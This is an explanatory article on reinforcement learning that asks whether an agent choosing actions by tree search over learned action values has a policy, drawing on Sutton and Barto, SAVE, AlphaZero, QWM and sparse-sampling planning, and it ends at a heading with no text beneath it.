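# Whether an agent that learns action values and chooses by tree search has a policy

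## Policies, action values and tree search

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The usual aim is to learn a good policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation the agent may meet. In many systems, a neural network takes in the situation and outputs an action, so the policy is easy to identify as the function the network computes.

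Some agents have no component that maps a position straight to a move. One example is a board game program made up of a scoring network and a search routine. The network takes a position and a legal move and estimates how well the game will go after that move. The search routine plays out continuations in a simulator of the game, using the scores to decide which ones to explore further, and after perhaps a few hundred of them it plays the move that has done best. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, trained agents of this kind for Atari games and physical reasoning tasks. The program's policy could be the scores, the search or the combination of the two, or the program may have no policy at all. The answer depends largely on definitions, which rest on a small amount of mathematics.

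### The decision problem

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment. At time step t the agent observes a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so p needs no other input. The reward comes from outside the agent because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

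What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the total of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. In a game that is sure to end, γ can be exactly 1.

A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. Under ε-greedy, a common stochastic policy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value.

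Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π from there. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, whether or not π would select it, and follows π afterwards. Both have the subscript π because a value always depends on how the agent goes on to act.

In an exercise in the book, an agent at a junction chooses to go left or right, returns, and repeats this forever. Going left earns 1 at once and nothing on the way back, while going right earns nothing at once and 2 on the way back. With discount factor γ, always going left is worth 1/(1 − γ²) at the junction and always going right is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²). The two tie at γ = 0.5, and an agent with a higher γ should go right. At γ = 0.9 the values are about 5.26 and 9.47. Going left now is then worth about 5.26 if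 the agent keeps going left afterwards, but about 8.67 if it always goes right afterwards, so the value of the same action in the same state depends on the policy the agent follows next.

### Learning action values

The optimal action value Q∗(s, a) is the highest value that any policy can achieve after taking a in s. It satisfies a recursive condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(Sₜ₊₁, a′) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a ]

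E is the expected value over the next states and rewards that p allows, and maxₐ′ selects the best action a′ available in the next state. The value of an action is therefore its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent that had Q∗ could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, without a model or looking ahead. Sutton and Barto remark that the action-value function in effect caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches. An agent that had only the optimal state values V∗ would have to do that one-step search itself, which requires knowing p.

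Nobody can solve the equation exactly for problems of interesting size. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Agents therefore estimate Q∗ from experience, and the best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each step the agent makes this correction:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [ Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Q without the star is the current estimate, and the arrow means "replace with". The first two terms in the bracket form a new estimate from the reward received and the agent's current estimate of the next state's value. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves towards the new estimate. If Q is a table with one entry per state and action, the estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps updating every entry and the step sizes shrink at a suitable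 rate. If a neural network replaces the table, each update changes the estimates for many states together, which lets the agent generalise to states it has never seen. The convergence guarantee for tables does not apply to neural networks.

Because of the maximum in the update, a Q-learning agent learns the values of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest learned value, even while the agent takes other actions to explore. The policy whose values the agent is learning is called the target policy. The policy that acts in the environment is called the behaviour policy, and in Q-learning it is often ε-greedy.

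A gap between the target policy and the behaviour policy can reduce the reward an agent collects. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid in which the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learned the values of its target policy, which follows the edge and is optimal for an agent that never acts at random. But the agent's random actions sometimes took it off the cliff, and it collected less reward per episode than an agent using Sarsa, a related method that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The Sarsa agent learned a longer path, well away from the cliff.

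### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods leave action values aside and adjust the policy itself. The policy becomes a function π(a|s, θ) with a list of parameters θ, typically the weights of a network. For each action the network computes a number that Sutton and Barto call a preference. A soft-max function then exponentiates the preferences and scales them so that they sum to 1, which turns them into probabilities. Training moves θ in whatever direction raises the expected return. In REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, the agent finishes an episode and then, for each step in it, makes the update

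θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

The gradient ∇ ln π points in the direction in which a small change to θ most increases the probability of repeating the action Aₜ in that state. The update multiplies this gradient by the return Gₜ and uses no estimate of Q. A high return therefore raises the action's probability a lot, while a low return raises it slightly or lowers it.

REINFORCE tends to learn slowly because the return of a single episode is noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by also learning a value function. The actor is the parameterised policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the state value. In the simplest version, the agent replaces Gₜ in the update above with the critic's error, Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ). If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The agent also uses this error to correct the critic.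 After training, the agent can discard the critic without affecting its choices, because the actor alone selects actions.

A policy network and an action-value network may both output one number per action. An action value predicts the return, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. The policy network's numbers are preferences rather than predictions, and training may increase an action's preference without limit if that action is always best.

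The two approaches can also lead to different behaviour. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor of three squares that the agent cannot tell apart. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the left and right actions are reversed in the middle square. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 must go mostly right or mostly left, and its expected return from the start is then worse than −44 or −82 respectively. A policy-gradient agent can learn to go right with probability 0.59, raising its expected return to about −11.6. Sutton and Barto write of methods that select actions from learned values that "their policies would not even exist without the action-value estimates".

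| Method | What the agent stores | What the stored part outputs for a state | How it gets an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Action values | An estimated return for each action | Takes the highest, with some random exploration |
| REINFORCE | Policy parameters | A probability for each action | Draws from the probabilities |
| Actor-critic | Policy parameters and state values | Probabilities from the actor, an estimated return from the critic | Draws from the actor's probabilities |
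| Action values with tree search | Action values and a model | An estimated return for each action | Runs the search and takes the action that comes out ahead |

### Models and planning at decision time

The method in the last row of the table needs a model, which is anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to an action. Some models list every possible outcome with its probability. Others, called sample models, generate one outcome at a time with the right frequencies and are often far easier to write. For example, a program that rolls twelve simulated dice and adds them up takes a few lines of code, while working out the probability of every total takes more care. The rules of a board game supply most of the model, but in other settings the agent may have to learn it.

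Sutton and Barto use "planning" for any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. An agent can plan in the background, using simulated experience to improve its stored values for many states before it meets them. It can also plan at decision time, starting a computation when it meets a state, finishing with a single action, and beginning again at the next state. The values and policy from decision-time planning are specific to the current state, and the agent typically discards them after it acts. This loses little in a game with so many positions that the same one is unlikely to come up again.

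An agent that already has action values can still benefit from search because those values are only estimates. A search that looks k steps ahead takes the rewards for those steps from the model and uses the learned values only at the furthest step, where discounting shrinks any error in them by a factor of γᵏ. A search that reaches the end of the game does not need the learned values at all. Sutton and Barto conclude that deeper search will usually give better choices when the model is perfect and the action values are imperfect, though they note that exceptions exist. In TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, deeper search produced better moves but took longer. Search takes time at every decision, so an agent that has to react in milliseconds may do better to plan in the background.

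### The search loop

A game like Go has too many possible continuations to examine them all, so a search has to be selective. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, does this by sampling. It grows a tree in which the root is the current state, the branches are actions, and the other nodes are the states those actions lead to. Each branch stores its visit count and the average of the returns that followed. The program repeats a four-step loop until its search budget runs out.

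1. Selection. From the root, the program follows branches down to the edge of the tree. A rule called the tree policy picks each branch, favouring those with high averages but also giving some attention to those with few visits.
2. Expansion. At the edge, the program adds one or more new nodes for actions it has not yet tried there.
3. Evaluation. The program estimates how good the new node is. In the basic version it plays a simulated episode to the end with a quick and often random rule, the rollout policy, and records the return. Other versions, AlphaZero's among them, ask a learned value function instead.
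4. Backup. The result travels back up the path to the root, and the program updates the count and the average on every branch it passed through. A branch that averaged 0.5 over four visits and now receives a 1 moves to 0.6.

Each simulation updates the averages that guide later selections, so the search gradually concentrates on lines of play that have gone well. The tree builds up a small table of action values for the states just ahead, which covers those states in far more detail than any estimate meant for the whole game.

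When the budget runs out, the program uses these statistics to choose a real move. It may take the root action with the highest average or the one with the most visits. Using visit counts guards against choosing an action that looks good after a few lucky simulations. This final choice follows a different rule from the tree policy, which chooses where to search next and sometimes picks a doubtful branch because little is known about it. After the environment responds, the program may keep the part of the tree below the new state and discard the rest.

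The game-playing program from the start of this section stores action values and a model, builds a tree for the current position, makes a move and discards most of the tree. On one view, any rule that leads from situations to actions is a policy, so the scoring network and the search together make up the program's policy. On another, a policy must be something the agent has learned and stored, so a program that works out each move afresh has values and a planner but no policy. On a third view, the program has several policies, including the greedy policy that its action values imply, the tree policy inside the search, and the search-based policy that its actual moves follow.

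## How an agent chooses by searching over learned action values

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents that use a method called SAVE (Search with Amortized Value Estimates) to play Atari games and solve physical reasoning tasks. Like the board game program described earlier, a SAVE agent has a simulator and a network that estimates action values, but no policy network.

Earlier agents wasted much of what their searches computed. Some discarded the values once they had picked an action, and others kept only a count of how often the search had tried each action. These agents needed hundreds or thousands of simulations per action during training, and some used more than a million per decision afterwards, which is impractical when the simulator is slow. A SAVE agent trains its network on the values from each search, so later searches begin with better estimates and can stop sooner.

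### One decision, step by step

Let Qθ(s, a) be the learned value, where θ stands for the network's weights, and let Qₖ(s, a) be the search's estimate after k simulations. The search begins as if it had already tried every action once and received a return equal to the learned value. Each visit count N(s, a) therefore starts at 1, and Q₀ equals Qθ. Hamrick and colleagues call the learned value a prior because it is the agent's estimate before the search gathers any evidence.

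Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree. At every state it takes the action that maximises

Qₖ(s, a) + c √( ln Σ N(s, b) / N(s, a) )

The sum runs over all the actions b available in s, and c is a constant, set to 2 in most of the experiments. The second term is an exploration bonus. If the visit counts in a state add up to 10, the bonus is about 1.52c for an action with one visit and about 0.68c for an action with five. This is the standard tree policy for MCTS, called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees).

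When a simulation adds a new state to the tree, the agent estimates the state's value as the highest learned action value there, V(s) = maxₐ Qθ(s, a). The same network therefore supplies both the prior and the value estimate.

If a simulation passed through a state at step t and ended in a new state at step T, the backed-up return for that earlier state is

R = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ V(s_T)

The rewards come from the simulator, and only the last term comes from the network. Each action on the path then gets a new search value, the average of its learned value and all the returns it has received:

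Qₖ(s, a) = [ Qθ(s, a) + R₁ + R₂ + … ] / N(s, a)

N includes the imaginary first visit, so the learned value has the same weight in the average as the return from one simulation. That weight is one half after one return and one tenth after nine.

The imaginary visit matters most when there are many actions. Under plain UCT, an action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search must try every action in a state once before it can go deeper. With 100 actions and ten simulations, it would never get past the first step. A SAVE search can start with the actions that have high learned values and spend its remaining simulations on what follows them.

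When the budget runs out, the agent makes an ε-greedy choice from the search values at the root, comparing only the actions that at least one simulation has tried. It ignores an untried action even if its value is higher, so apart from random exploration, it never acts on an estimate the search has not checked.

### One set of values, several choices

A small example shows how much the search can change. Let the discount be 1. In state s the agent can go left (L) or right (R), with learned values of 0.6 and 0.5. L leads to state x, where two actions have learned values of 0.4 and 0.3. Both end the episode and give rewards equal to their learned values. R leads to state y, where two actions have learned values of 0.8 and 0.2. These also end the episode, but give rewards of only 0.1 and 0.2. There are no other rewards. The best plan is to go left and collect 0.4, since going right yields at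 most 0.2.

| Simulations | Path of the latest simulation | Return | Value of L | Value of R | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.60 | 0.50 | L |
| 1 | L to x | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | L |
| 2 | R to y | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.65 | R |
| 3 | R to y, then y's first action | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.467 | L |

The first simulation goes left, because L has the higher value and the two bonuses are equal. State x is new, so the simulation stops there and returns the best learned value in x, which is 0.4. The average for L falls to (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. The two actions now have equal values, but only L has been simulated, so the agent would still play L.

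The second simulation goes right because R has fewer visits and so a larger bonus. It stops at y and returns 0.8, which raises R's average to (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. An agent that stopped searching here would go right. The third simulation also goes right but continues past y. It takes the action with the learned value of 0.8, reaches the end of the episode and receives the true reward of 0.1. R's average drops to (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.467, and L is ahead again. These paths are the same for any positive value of c.

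The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the same Q-function has produced different choices at different search budgets. To predict this agent's action, an observer would need to know the budget, the simulator and the selection rules as well as the learned values.

The example also shows that a little search can be worse than none. Two simulations were enough to reach y, where the learned value was badly wrong, but too few to reach the reward that would have corrected it. Taking the maximum in a new state makes this more likely, since the highest of several estimates is often too high. Even the third simulation does little to settle the choice, because a fourth would go left, return 0.4 and make the two actions' averages equal at about 0.467. In a long search the averages approach 0.4 for L and 0.2 for R, so L is clearly better.

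### Training the network on the search

After each action, the agent stores what happened in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which it later draws batches for training. Each entry holds the state, action, reward and next state, as in ordinary Q-learning, and also the search values of all the actions at the root. The training loss has two parts:

loss = β₁ × Q-learning loss + β₂ × amortisation loss

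The Q-learning loss moves the network's values towards the rewards the agent received, and the amortisation loss moves them towards the results of the search. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the relative weight of the two losses. In the block-building tasks, Hamrick and colleagues started with β₂ at zero and raised it over the first 50,000 episodes, so the network learned mostly from real experience until its values were good enough to guide a search.

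To compute the amortisation loss, the agent turns both sets of values into probabilities with a soft-max. If p(a) comes from the search values and q(a) from the learned values, the loss for one state is

− Σ p(a) ln q(a)

This is the cross-entropy between p and q, and it is smallest when q equals p. In the example, the learned values of 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.525 and 0.475. The search values after three simulations become 0.508 and 0.492, so training on them would narrow the gap between L and R. Training on the values after two simulations, 0.463 and 0.537, would push the network towards the wrong action.

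A soft-max depends only on the differences between values. Adding 1 to both actions' values would leave the amortisation loss unchanged, so the network cannot learn from this loss how large the returns are; it learns that from the Q-learning loss.

Training needs the search values to correct errors that the agent's own experience doesn't expose. Suppose the network greatly overrates an action, but the search shows that it is poor and the agent plays another. Q-learning alone cannot correct the overestimate, because the agent never experiences the poor action. The amortisation loss can correct it by training the network on the search values, without the agent having to make the mistake.

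### Tightrope

Hamrick and colleagues designed a toy problem, Tightrope, to test SAVE when most actions are bad and few simulations are available. It is a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. A fixed percentage of the actions end the episode immediately, and the rest move the agent to the next state. When that percentage is 95%, only five actions per state are safe, and an agent acting at random would cross the whole chain about once in 10¹³ attempts. In the dense version, every safe step earns a reward of 0.1. In the sparse version, the agent earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches a final state, whose position in the chain varies between episodes.

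"Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates" compares four agents, storing values in tables to avoid neural network errors. The first is SAVE, and the second uses UCT with random playouts and learns nothing. The third trains with Q-learning and searches only when tested. The fourth, PUCT, follows the design of AlphaZero, which learns a policy from the visit counts of its searches.

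After 500 training episodes, SAVE solved every version with dense rewards and most of those with sparse rewards. Pure search did poorly. The Q-learning agent learned slowly, especially with sparse rewards, and adding search at test time helped it little. PUCT did well with large search budgets but struggled with small ones when most actions were fatal. The results followed the same pattern with neural networks, 95% fatal actions and ten simulations per decision, and PUCT did worse than Q-learning without search. PUCT needed a budget of about 50 simulations or more to perform well.

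Training a policy on visit counts works poorly at this scale. Ten simulations that each try a different untested action have only about a 40% chance of finding one of the five safe ones. Training on the counts makes the policy more likely to choose whatever actions the search tried, including the fatal ones. A SAVE agent records that those actions returned nothing, so its learned values don't steer later searches towards them. However, Tightrope was built to expose this weakness, and both methods solved it reliably when the search budget was large.

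### Construction

The Construction tasks are closer to a practical problem. The agent stacks blocks in a simulated physical scene while avoiding obstacles. In Connecting, it must link a point in the air to the floor, and in Covering, it must shelter obstacles from above without touching them. Covering Hard also limits the number of blocks. A state can offer tens of thousands of actions, and the simulator is so slow that running more than 10 or 20 simulations per decision is impractical.

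Hamrick and colleagues trained SAVE with ten simulations per decision and tested it with 0 to 50. The first of three baselines was the same agent without the amortisation loss. The second learned by Q-learning alone and could use search when tested. The third was a UCT search with 1,000 simulations per decision, which used a previously trained value function to evaluate new states but no learned prior to choose between actions.

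SAVE earned the highest reward on all three tasks. The UCT search did poorly even with 1,000 simulations, a hundred times SAVE's training budget, because that many simulations cannot cover tens of thousands of actions. Q-learning did better than UCT, but searching with the Q-learned values at test time improved its results little or not at all.

The agent trained without the amortisation loss is the most informative about policies. With no simulations at test time, it took the action with the highest learned value, and its performance collapsed. It did considerably better with about ten simulations, as in training. In Covering and Covering Hard, larger budgets then made it worse. Its searches in training had steered it away from bad actions, so its network had never learned how bad they were. A small search could catch some of these errors, but a larger one evaluated more new states with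 the same faulty values and passed the errors back up the tree.

This agent's greedy policy and search-based policy differ greatly, even though both use the same learned values. Someone who looked only at its Q-function would have expected it to build badly. The amortisation loss brings the two policies closer by training the learned values to agree with the search. In the full SAVE agent, search at test time usually gave only a small further improvement, and most of the benefit came from searching during training.

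Further tests on Covering examined the design choices separately. Performance fell sharply without the Q-learning loss. An agent that used the squared difference between the two sets of values as its amortisation loss did worse on average than one with no amortisation loss. Ten simulations give noisy estimates, and the squared difference trains the network to copy the noise, while cross-entropy trains it to match only the relative sizes of the values. For the final choice of action, an ε-greedy rule clearly outperformed sampling in proportion to visit counts or to a soft-max of the search values, probably because random exploration occasionally corrects values that neither the search nor the agent's usual behaviour would test.

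In Covering, SAVE still reached higher rewards than Q-learning when the comparison counted simulated steps as experience. The same was true in Marble Run, a harder task in which the agent builds a track to carry a marble to a target. Counting simulated steps matters because ten simulations per decision give SAVE ten times as much data as Q-learning, and that extra data might otherwise explain the difference.

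On each of 14 Atari games, SAVE with ten simulations matched or beat a strong Q-learning agent with comparable training. The median improvement was 40%, but improvements ranged from 0.5% in Hero to more than 1,700% in Frostbite, and each game's score is an average of only three training runs. The agent had a perfect simulator in all of these experiments, so they do not test how well SAVE performs with an inaccurate model.

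### AlphaZero's policy network and visit counts

AlphaZero also combines a neural network with MCTS, but it stores and uses different quantities. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was trained on chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The move probabilities are a stored policy in the ordinary sense, and AlphaZero could play from them directly, but in a game it uses them to guide a search.

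The probabilities enter through the exploration bonus. In the version that Hamrick and colleagues used for their PUCT agent, the search picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √( Σ N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

P(s, a) is the policy's probability for the action. After 100 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 5c, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.1c. The search therefore tries moves with high probabilities early and may rarely try the others. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and the simulation results have more influence on whether the search selects it.

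*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, starts the Q in this formula at 0 for each new branch, with a visit count of 0 and a probability from the policy network. The search then builds up the action values from its own simulations. SAVE instead uses what the agent has learned about an action to set that action's starting value.

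After a search, SAVE also chooses its move differently from AlphaZero, by comparing average values rather than visit counts. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move and picks each move with a probability proportional to its visits at the root, which keeps its games varied. In evaluation matches, it plays the most-visited move. In the worked example, R has two visits after three simulations and L has one, so an agent that plays the most-visited move would go right, while SAVE goes left because L has the higher average. With hundreds of simulations, the two rules usually agree because the search keeps returning to the actions that do well.

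AlphaZero trains its policy to match the visit proportions from the search and its value estimate to match the result of the game. The stored policy therefore becomes a compressed record of earlier searches, much as SAVE's network becomes a record of earlier search values. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises the theoretical basis for the visit proportions, which approximate the solution to a constrained policy improvement problem.

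Visit counts can work at small search budgets. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned to play well with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the eight actions available. But six simulations are enough to try most of those eight actions and very few of the thousands available in Construction. The number of actions and the rarity of good ones probably contributed as much as the small budget to PUCT's failures in Construction and Tightrope.

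Averaging over simulations, as both agents do, can also reduce the effect of evaluation errors. Chess programs have traditionally used alpha-beta search, which scores a position by the best line of play it can find for each side. One large error in the evaluation of a distant position can therefore determine the score at the root. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel when a search averages over many positions. In the worked example, the mistaken 0.8 at y decided the choice after two simulations, but one more return outweighed it.

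### Searching among a policy's proposals

SAVE and AlphaZero choose from a list of possible actions. A robot arm's action may instead be seven continuous numbers, and no search can score every combination. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, QWM, in which a policy proposes a few actions and a tree search chooses among them. QWM learns action values by Q-learning. Its simulator is a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

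QWM can build on several existing algorithms, and Dong and colleagues tried it with two, EXPO and RLPD. EXPO has two policy networks: a base policy that suggests actions, and an edit policy that makes small changes to them that should raise their learned values. RLPD has one policy network, which draws its actions from a normal distribution. In both algorithms, a separate network, the critic, learns the action values.

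At each decision the policy proposes N actions, eight in the main experiments. The world model predicts where each one leads, the policy proposes further actions from those states, and the process repeats down to a depth D. The number of paths grows quickly, so the search follows only those with the highest discounted sums of learned values. It then scores each of the original proposals:

score(s₀, a) = ½ [ Q(s₀, a) + r(s₀, a) + λV(s₁) ]

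Q(s₀, a) is the critic's direct estimate, r is the predicted reward, s₁ is the predicted next state, and λ is a discount that applies only inside the tree. V(s₁) in turn averages the critic's value for the actions proposed at s₁ with an estimate from looking another step ahead. The direct estimate does not depend on the world model, but it is only as good as the critic. The look-ahead uses more information but becomes less reliable as the world model's errors build up. The agent then either executes the proposal with the highest score or samples one with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores.

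In these robot tasks the agent receives a reward only on completing the task, and Dong and colleagues did not train the world model to predict rewards, so the term r drops out in practice. A SAVE search can reach real rewards in its simulator and use them to correct the network, as happened on the third simulation of the worked example. A QWM search can only compare the critic's value estimates for the current state with those for states the world model predicts.

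QWM also differs from SAVE in how it trains. Its critic and policies learn only from transitions in the real environment, which in these experiments was a robot simulation separate from the world model. QWM has no amortisation loss and never uses the tree scores as training targets. Dong and colleagues chose this design because an agent that learns from imagined experience also learns its world model's mistakes. The search still affects learning indirectly, because it determines the agent's actions and therefore which transitions the agent learns from.

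QWM was tested on four tasks from Robomimic, a set of robot manipulation problems that range from lifting an object to assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. It learned faster than the algorithms that used no world model. It improved on EXPO and RLPD, with the largest gains over EXPO on the harder tasks. TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, which use a learned model in training, succeeded only on the lifting task within the same number of steps. On five tasks with camera images, QWM also improved on EXPO overall. In that experiment, search was used only to collect training data because running a large video model required so much computation, and the policy acted without search when tested.

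On the Robomimic tasks, Dong and colleagues compared searching only during data collection, only during evaluation, and during both. Searching during both gave the most consistent improvement. Searching during data collection gave the networks better experience to learn from, while searching during evaluation improved the agent's actions without changing any network.

A search depth of 2 generally worked best. A depth of 1 missed useful consequences, and greater depths brought in more prediction error. Having too few proposals also hurt because it left little to choose between, while having too many made the search more likely to find an action whose score was high by mistake. The number of paths the search kept made little difference.

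The best tree discount was also low, at around λ = 0.2. Under the scoring formula with a depth of 2, this gives the critic's values at the next state only a tenth of the weight of its direct estimate. If one proposal has a direct estimate of 0.60 and another has 0.55, the second wins only if its predicted next state is better by about 0.5. At these settings the search mostly matters when direct estimates are close, and it seldom changes which proposal is chosen. The exact optimum is uncertain, because the settings listed for the main experiments give a depth of 4 and a discount of 0.1. The two accounts may treat the factor of ½ differently, which could explain the different discounts but not the different depths.

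QWM, unlike SAVE, clearly has policy networks. A network proposes every action the robot could take, and it could control the robot on its own. When the search is running, it makes the final choice among the proposals, so the robot can behave differently than it would under the network alone. The network also limits the choice of action more strictly than AlphaZero's policy does. AlphaZero's search can reach a move that its policy gives a low probability if it runs for long enough, but QWM cannot execute an action that its policy did not propose.

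The final choice matters more when the proposals differ more. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) examined this for a different kind of robot model, one that predicts both actions and future images. In each of 64 states from four tasks, 16 candidate action sequences were generated and run to their outcomes. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time and choosing by a learned value 51.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have raised the rate only to 59.4%, because in 51 of the 64 states the candidates either all succeeded or all failed.

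## The view that any rule for choosing actions is a policy

Sutton and Barto's textbook takes the broadest view of what counts as a policy. It defines a policy as the agent's way of behaving at a given time or, roughly, a mapping from the states the agent perceives to the actions it takes in them. The mapping can be a simple function or a lookup table, but it also "may involve extensive computation such as a search process". By this definition, a SAVE agent has a policy, which is the mapping from states to the actions its search returns.

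Sutton and Barto add that a policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. SAVE's learned values are not a policy by that test, because the same values led to different choices in the worked example. On this view, the policy belongs to the whole agent rather than to its network.

### A planner that stores nothing

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved a theorem that only makes sense if any rule for choosing actions is a policy. They studied problems with too many states, perhaps infinitely many, to list a policy in a table, so they asked how much computation a planner needs to choose an action in one state. Seen this way, they write, a planning algorithm "is itself simply a policy", though it may need a lot of computation in each state.

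Their planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, it calls the simulator C times for each of the k available actions, which gives kC next states. It does the same from each of those, and continues to a depth of H. It assigns a value of zero to the states at the bottom of the tree and works back up with

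Q̂ₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ/C) Σ maxₐ′ Q̂ₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

The sum is over the C sampled next states s′, and h is the number of levels left below s. The planner takes the action with the highest estimate at the root, discards the tree and starts again in the next state. It samples every action equally often, unlike MCTS.

The sparse tree includes only C sampled next states per action, whereas a complete tree would have a branch for every possible next state, of which there might be infinitely many. The planner uses only the average value of the next states, and a small sample can estimate that average well even if it represents their distribution badly.

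The theorem states that for any tolerance ε there are values of C and H for which

|V^A(s) − V∗(s)| ≤ ε for every state s

where V^A is the value function of the policy that the algorithm A implements. The running time per decision grows as (kC)^H. C and H depend on the tolerance, the discount factor, the number of actions and the size of the rewards, but not on the number of states.

The proof tracks two errors. One comes from averaging over a sample, and with high probability it is at most some small λ. The other comes from using estimates for the next states in place of their true values. If the estimates n levels above the bottom are off by at most αₙ, the estimates one level higher are off by at most

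αₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + αₙ)

The zero values at the bottom of the tree may be off by as much as the largest possible return, but this error shrinks by a factor of γ at each level. The sampling errors add up to no more than λ/(1 − γ). With a deep enough tree and enough samples, the planner therefore nearly always picks an action close to the best.

The last step turns a claim about single decisions into one about behaviour over time. If a policy's expected shortfall from the best action is at most Δ in every state, its value is within Δ/(1 − γ) of optimal. For this to apply, the planner must choose well in every state it might reach, including states in which nobody has yet run it. This means treating the planner as a complete mapping from states to actions, even though no one ever writes the mapping out.

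The guarantee requires far too much computation to use directly. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formulas give a tree 79 levels deep and about 55 billion samples per action at every node. Kearns and colleagues also show that some exponential growth in computation is unavoidable. They construct a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly placed leaf, and any planner with access only to the simulator must make on the order of 2^H calls to find the reward.

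### How much looking ahead is worth

Learned values reduce the depth a planner needs to search. Kearns and colleagues suggest replacing the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimated values, and say that performance guarantees for this version are easy to make. They do not write out a guarantee for an exact search, but one follows from their proof.

Suppose an agent's state values are off by at most e. It looks exactly h steps ahead with a perfect model, considers every action and outcome, and takes the action that comes out best. Taking a maximum or an average cannot increase the largest error, and each step back towards the root multiplies the error by γ. The action values at the root are therefore off by at most γʰe. In the worst case, the search overrates a poor action by that amount and underrates the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can cost up to 2γʰe. The agent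 may make such a mistake at every step, which gives

loss ≤ 2γʰe / (1 − γ)

The final summation is the same one that Kearns and colleagues use, and they credit a similar earlier result to Satinder Singh and Richard Yee. For an agent that stores action values with errors of at most e and does no search, the formula also holds with h = 0. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the bounds are:

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss |
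|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.24 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so ten steps of lookahead guarantee the agent a return within 0.70 of the best achievable. The learned values are the same in every row. The bound limits the loss of the policy that the agent follows when it searches to that depth, so it applies only if the agent has such a policy.

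These are worst-case figures. An agent may lose much less, and in a particular problem a deeper search may do worse than a shallow one even though the bound on its loss is lower. The bound also requires an exhaustive search. With ten actions and no randomness, looking ten steps ahead means searching ten billion paths. MCTS examines only some of the paths, and its averages include the returns of poor actions it tried, so the bound does not apply to SAVE's searches. An imperfect model also adds errors that accumulate with depth, as in Dong and colleagues' robot experiments.

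The standard description of Q-learning also relies on the broad definition, because it includes a behaviour policy that chooses the agent's actions. In SAVE the search chooses the actions, so this description fits SAVE only if the search counts as a policy.

### Lookahead as a class of policy

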